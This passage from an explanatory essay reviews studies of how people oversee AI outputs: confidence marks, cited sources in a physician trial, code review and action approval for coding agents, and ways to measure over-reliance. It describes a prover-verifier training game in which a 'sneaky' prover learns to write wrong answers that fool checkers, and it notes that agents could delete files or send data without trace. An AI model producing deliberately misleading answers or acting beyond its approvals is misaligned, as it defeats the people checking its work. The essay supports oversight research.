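The threshold should be set by someone who would be harmed by missed errors. A software company may prefer fewer marks because customers find them annoying. Some of the programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to set the threshold themselves, and the word shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested let users do so. Such a control helps someone who works alone, but in an organisation a tired reviewer could use it to make the marks disappear. It makes more sense to let reviewers ask for more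 marks than the default, and to require a reason for fewer.

### Evidence beside the answer

A confidence display can show people which answers to check, but it doesn't give them the means to check them. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a confidence score of 0.4, someone who doesn't know the capital and has no atlas still can't check the answer.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers judge which answers were right, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Readers lacked the expertise, and gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

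Showing sources is the most common way to supply evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

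Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Reading the sources also gave them information about whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others.

The danger came from wrong answers that seemed supported. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions where the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong.

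| The physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports CORA's answer | 23 | 2 |
| At least one source supports it | 8 | 15 |

The numbers are small, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned to see good or bad sources. A persuasive wrong answer may make its sources look better, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from the sources. Even so, the results suggest that a designer should quote the relevant passage next to the claim, where a mismatch is easier to see than in a list of titles.

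Other ways of making answers look well supported carry a similar risk. *HoT* (2025) describes prompting models to highlight the facts in a question and the places where the reasoning uses them. With these highlights, people verified answers in 47 seconds instead of 62. They recognised more of the right answers (84.5%, up from 78.8%) but did worse on wrong answers, correctly judging only 54.8%. The highlights seem to have made all answers more believable.

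In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians saw either the visible reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's o3 or the output of the same model without tools. Seeing the model's work mainly helped them accept good advice. Distrust of correct outputs was 4.6% with the tools and 52.9% without them, while over-reliance on wrong outputs was 23.9% with the tools and 27.4% without them.

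Explanations don't reliably protect people from a bad model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm.

### How common over-reliance is

The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on which cases a study counts. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. Those 17 cases are 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The 35% measures how well people resist bad advice, while the 2.3% measures how much harm that advice does in practice. The second figure falls as the model improves, even if people become no more careful.

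This may explain some of the differences between other studies of professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, people made errors they would probably not have made without the AI, which it calls automation bias. Time pressure seemed to make these errors worse. It didn't make them more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to detect an increase. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, found that adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total.

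The low figure is reassuring about that AI system in that setting, but it doesn't show that pathologists would catch the system's errors if it started making more, for example after an update or in a hospital with different equipment.

### Tests, reviews and approvals for coding agents

Software is easier to check than medical advice because much of the checking can be automated. A failing test is evidence of an error, however confident the model is, and it often shows where to look. Passing tests are weaker evidence that the code is correct. In one coding task that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, the answer contained a surplus "0". Deleting it made the code pass every unit test, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

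*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote the tests, any misunderstanding of the task may appear in both the code and the tests. A supervisor can reduce that risk by writing some of the tests before the agent starts, or by having a different model write them from the specification alone.

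A separate AI reviewer can also catch errors. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the share of bugs that AI review agents caught rose from 47.7% in February to 71.9% in July. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of code is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, while the number of bugs that only a person would catch keeps shrinking.

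The argument is sound but incomplete, because the crossover point depends on which bugs the agent misses. If the agent catches 72 of 100 bugs, a person who catches half of the rest adds 14, but a person who catches only bugs the agent also catches adds none. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that people and agents tended to catch different bugs, and that some bugs required deep domain knowledge or evidence from running the program. This supports having people check the parts of the code where such knowledge matters and leaving routine inspection to the agent.

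An agent may be able to send data or delete files without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code isn't enough. Many tools therefore ask the developer to approve certain actions. These requests can easily cause alarm fatigue when few of them are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the tool asks 50 times a day, the developer sees a harmful request about once every 20 days. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites evidence that people become less attentive to repeated warnings and don't always understand the requests they approve.

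It also cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible response to too many prompts. The data don't show whether these users stopped the harmful actions. A tool can reduce the number of prompts by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Each prompt should list what will change, such as which files the agent will delete, so that the developer has something concrete to check.

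### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can also train the model to write answers that people can verify more easily. Training only for correct answers can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier.

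The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. The prover then trains to write solutions that the verifier accepts, earning a reward for correct ones in its "helpful" role and for wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trains again on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. A small verifier can't follow a solution that skips steps, so the helpful prover has to write them out. Training against the sneaky prover keeps the verifier from accepting solutions just because they look clear.

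During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then asked people with limited time to judge the solutions. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

The decline matters as much as the improvement because it shows that training against a verifier can also produce errors that people find harder to spot. A supervisor who receives a clear solution can't tell from its clarity which reward produced it. The verifier may help, since it was trained on deceptive solutions and can score each answer separately. The later trials with citations and highlights had no sneaky prover, yet people still accepted wrong answers that looked easy to check. Tests of legibility training therefore need to report people's accuracy on wrong answers separately from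 their accuracy on right ones.

### Testing the display in everyday use

Most of these trials lasted about an hour or less, while alarm fatigue and over-reliance can take weeks to develop. An organisation can measure both in its own work. It can use 20 of the 200 close checks on outputs picked at random from the 800 unmarked ones. In the review example, 5% of unmarked outputs are wrong, so a sample of 20 contains one error on average. After ten batches, the organisation will have checked 200 unmarked outputs and can estimate how many errors the signal misses.

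It can also plant known errors among the unmarked outputs and, before releasing the work, remove any that reviewers miss. If reviewers still catch 20% of errors in passing, they should find about four of 20 planted ones. The chance of finding none would be only about 1% ($0.8^{20}$), so finding none is strong evidence that they have stopped reading what the display doesn't mark. Planted errors among the marked outputs test for alarm fatigue in the same way. If reviewers used to find 16 of 20 and now find 8, their close checks have become as careless as those in the last row of the table, and the signal now helps them catch no more errors than random checking would.
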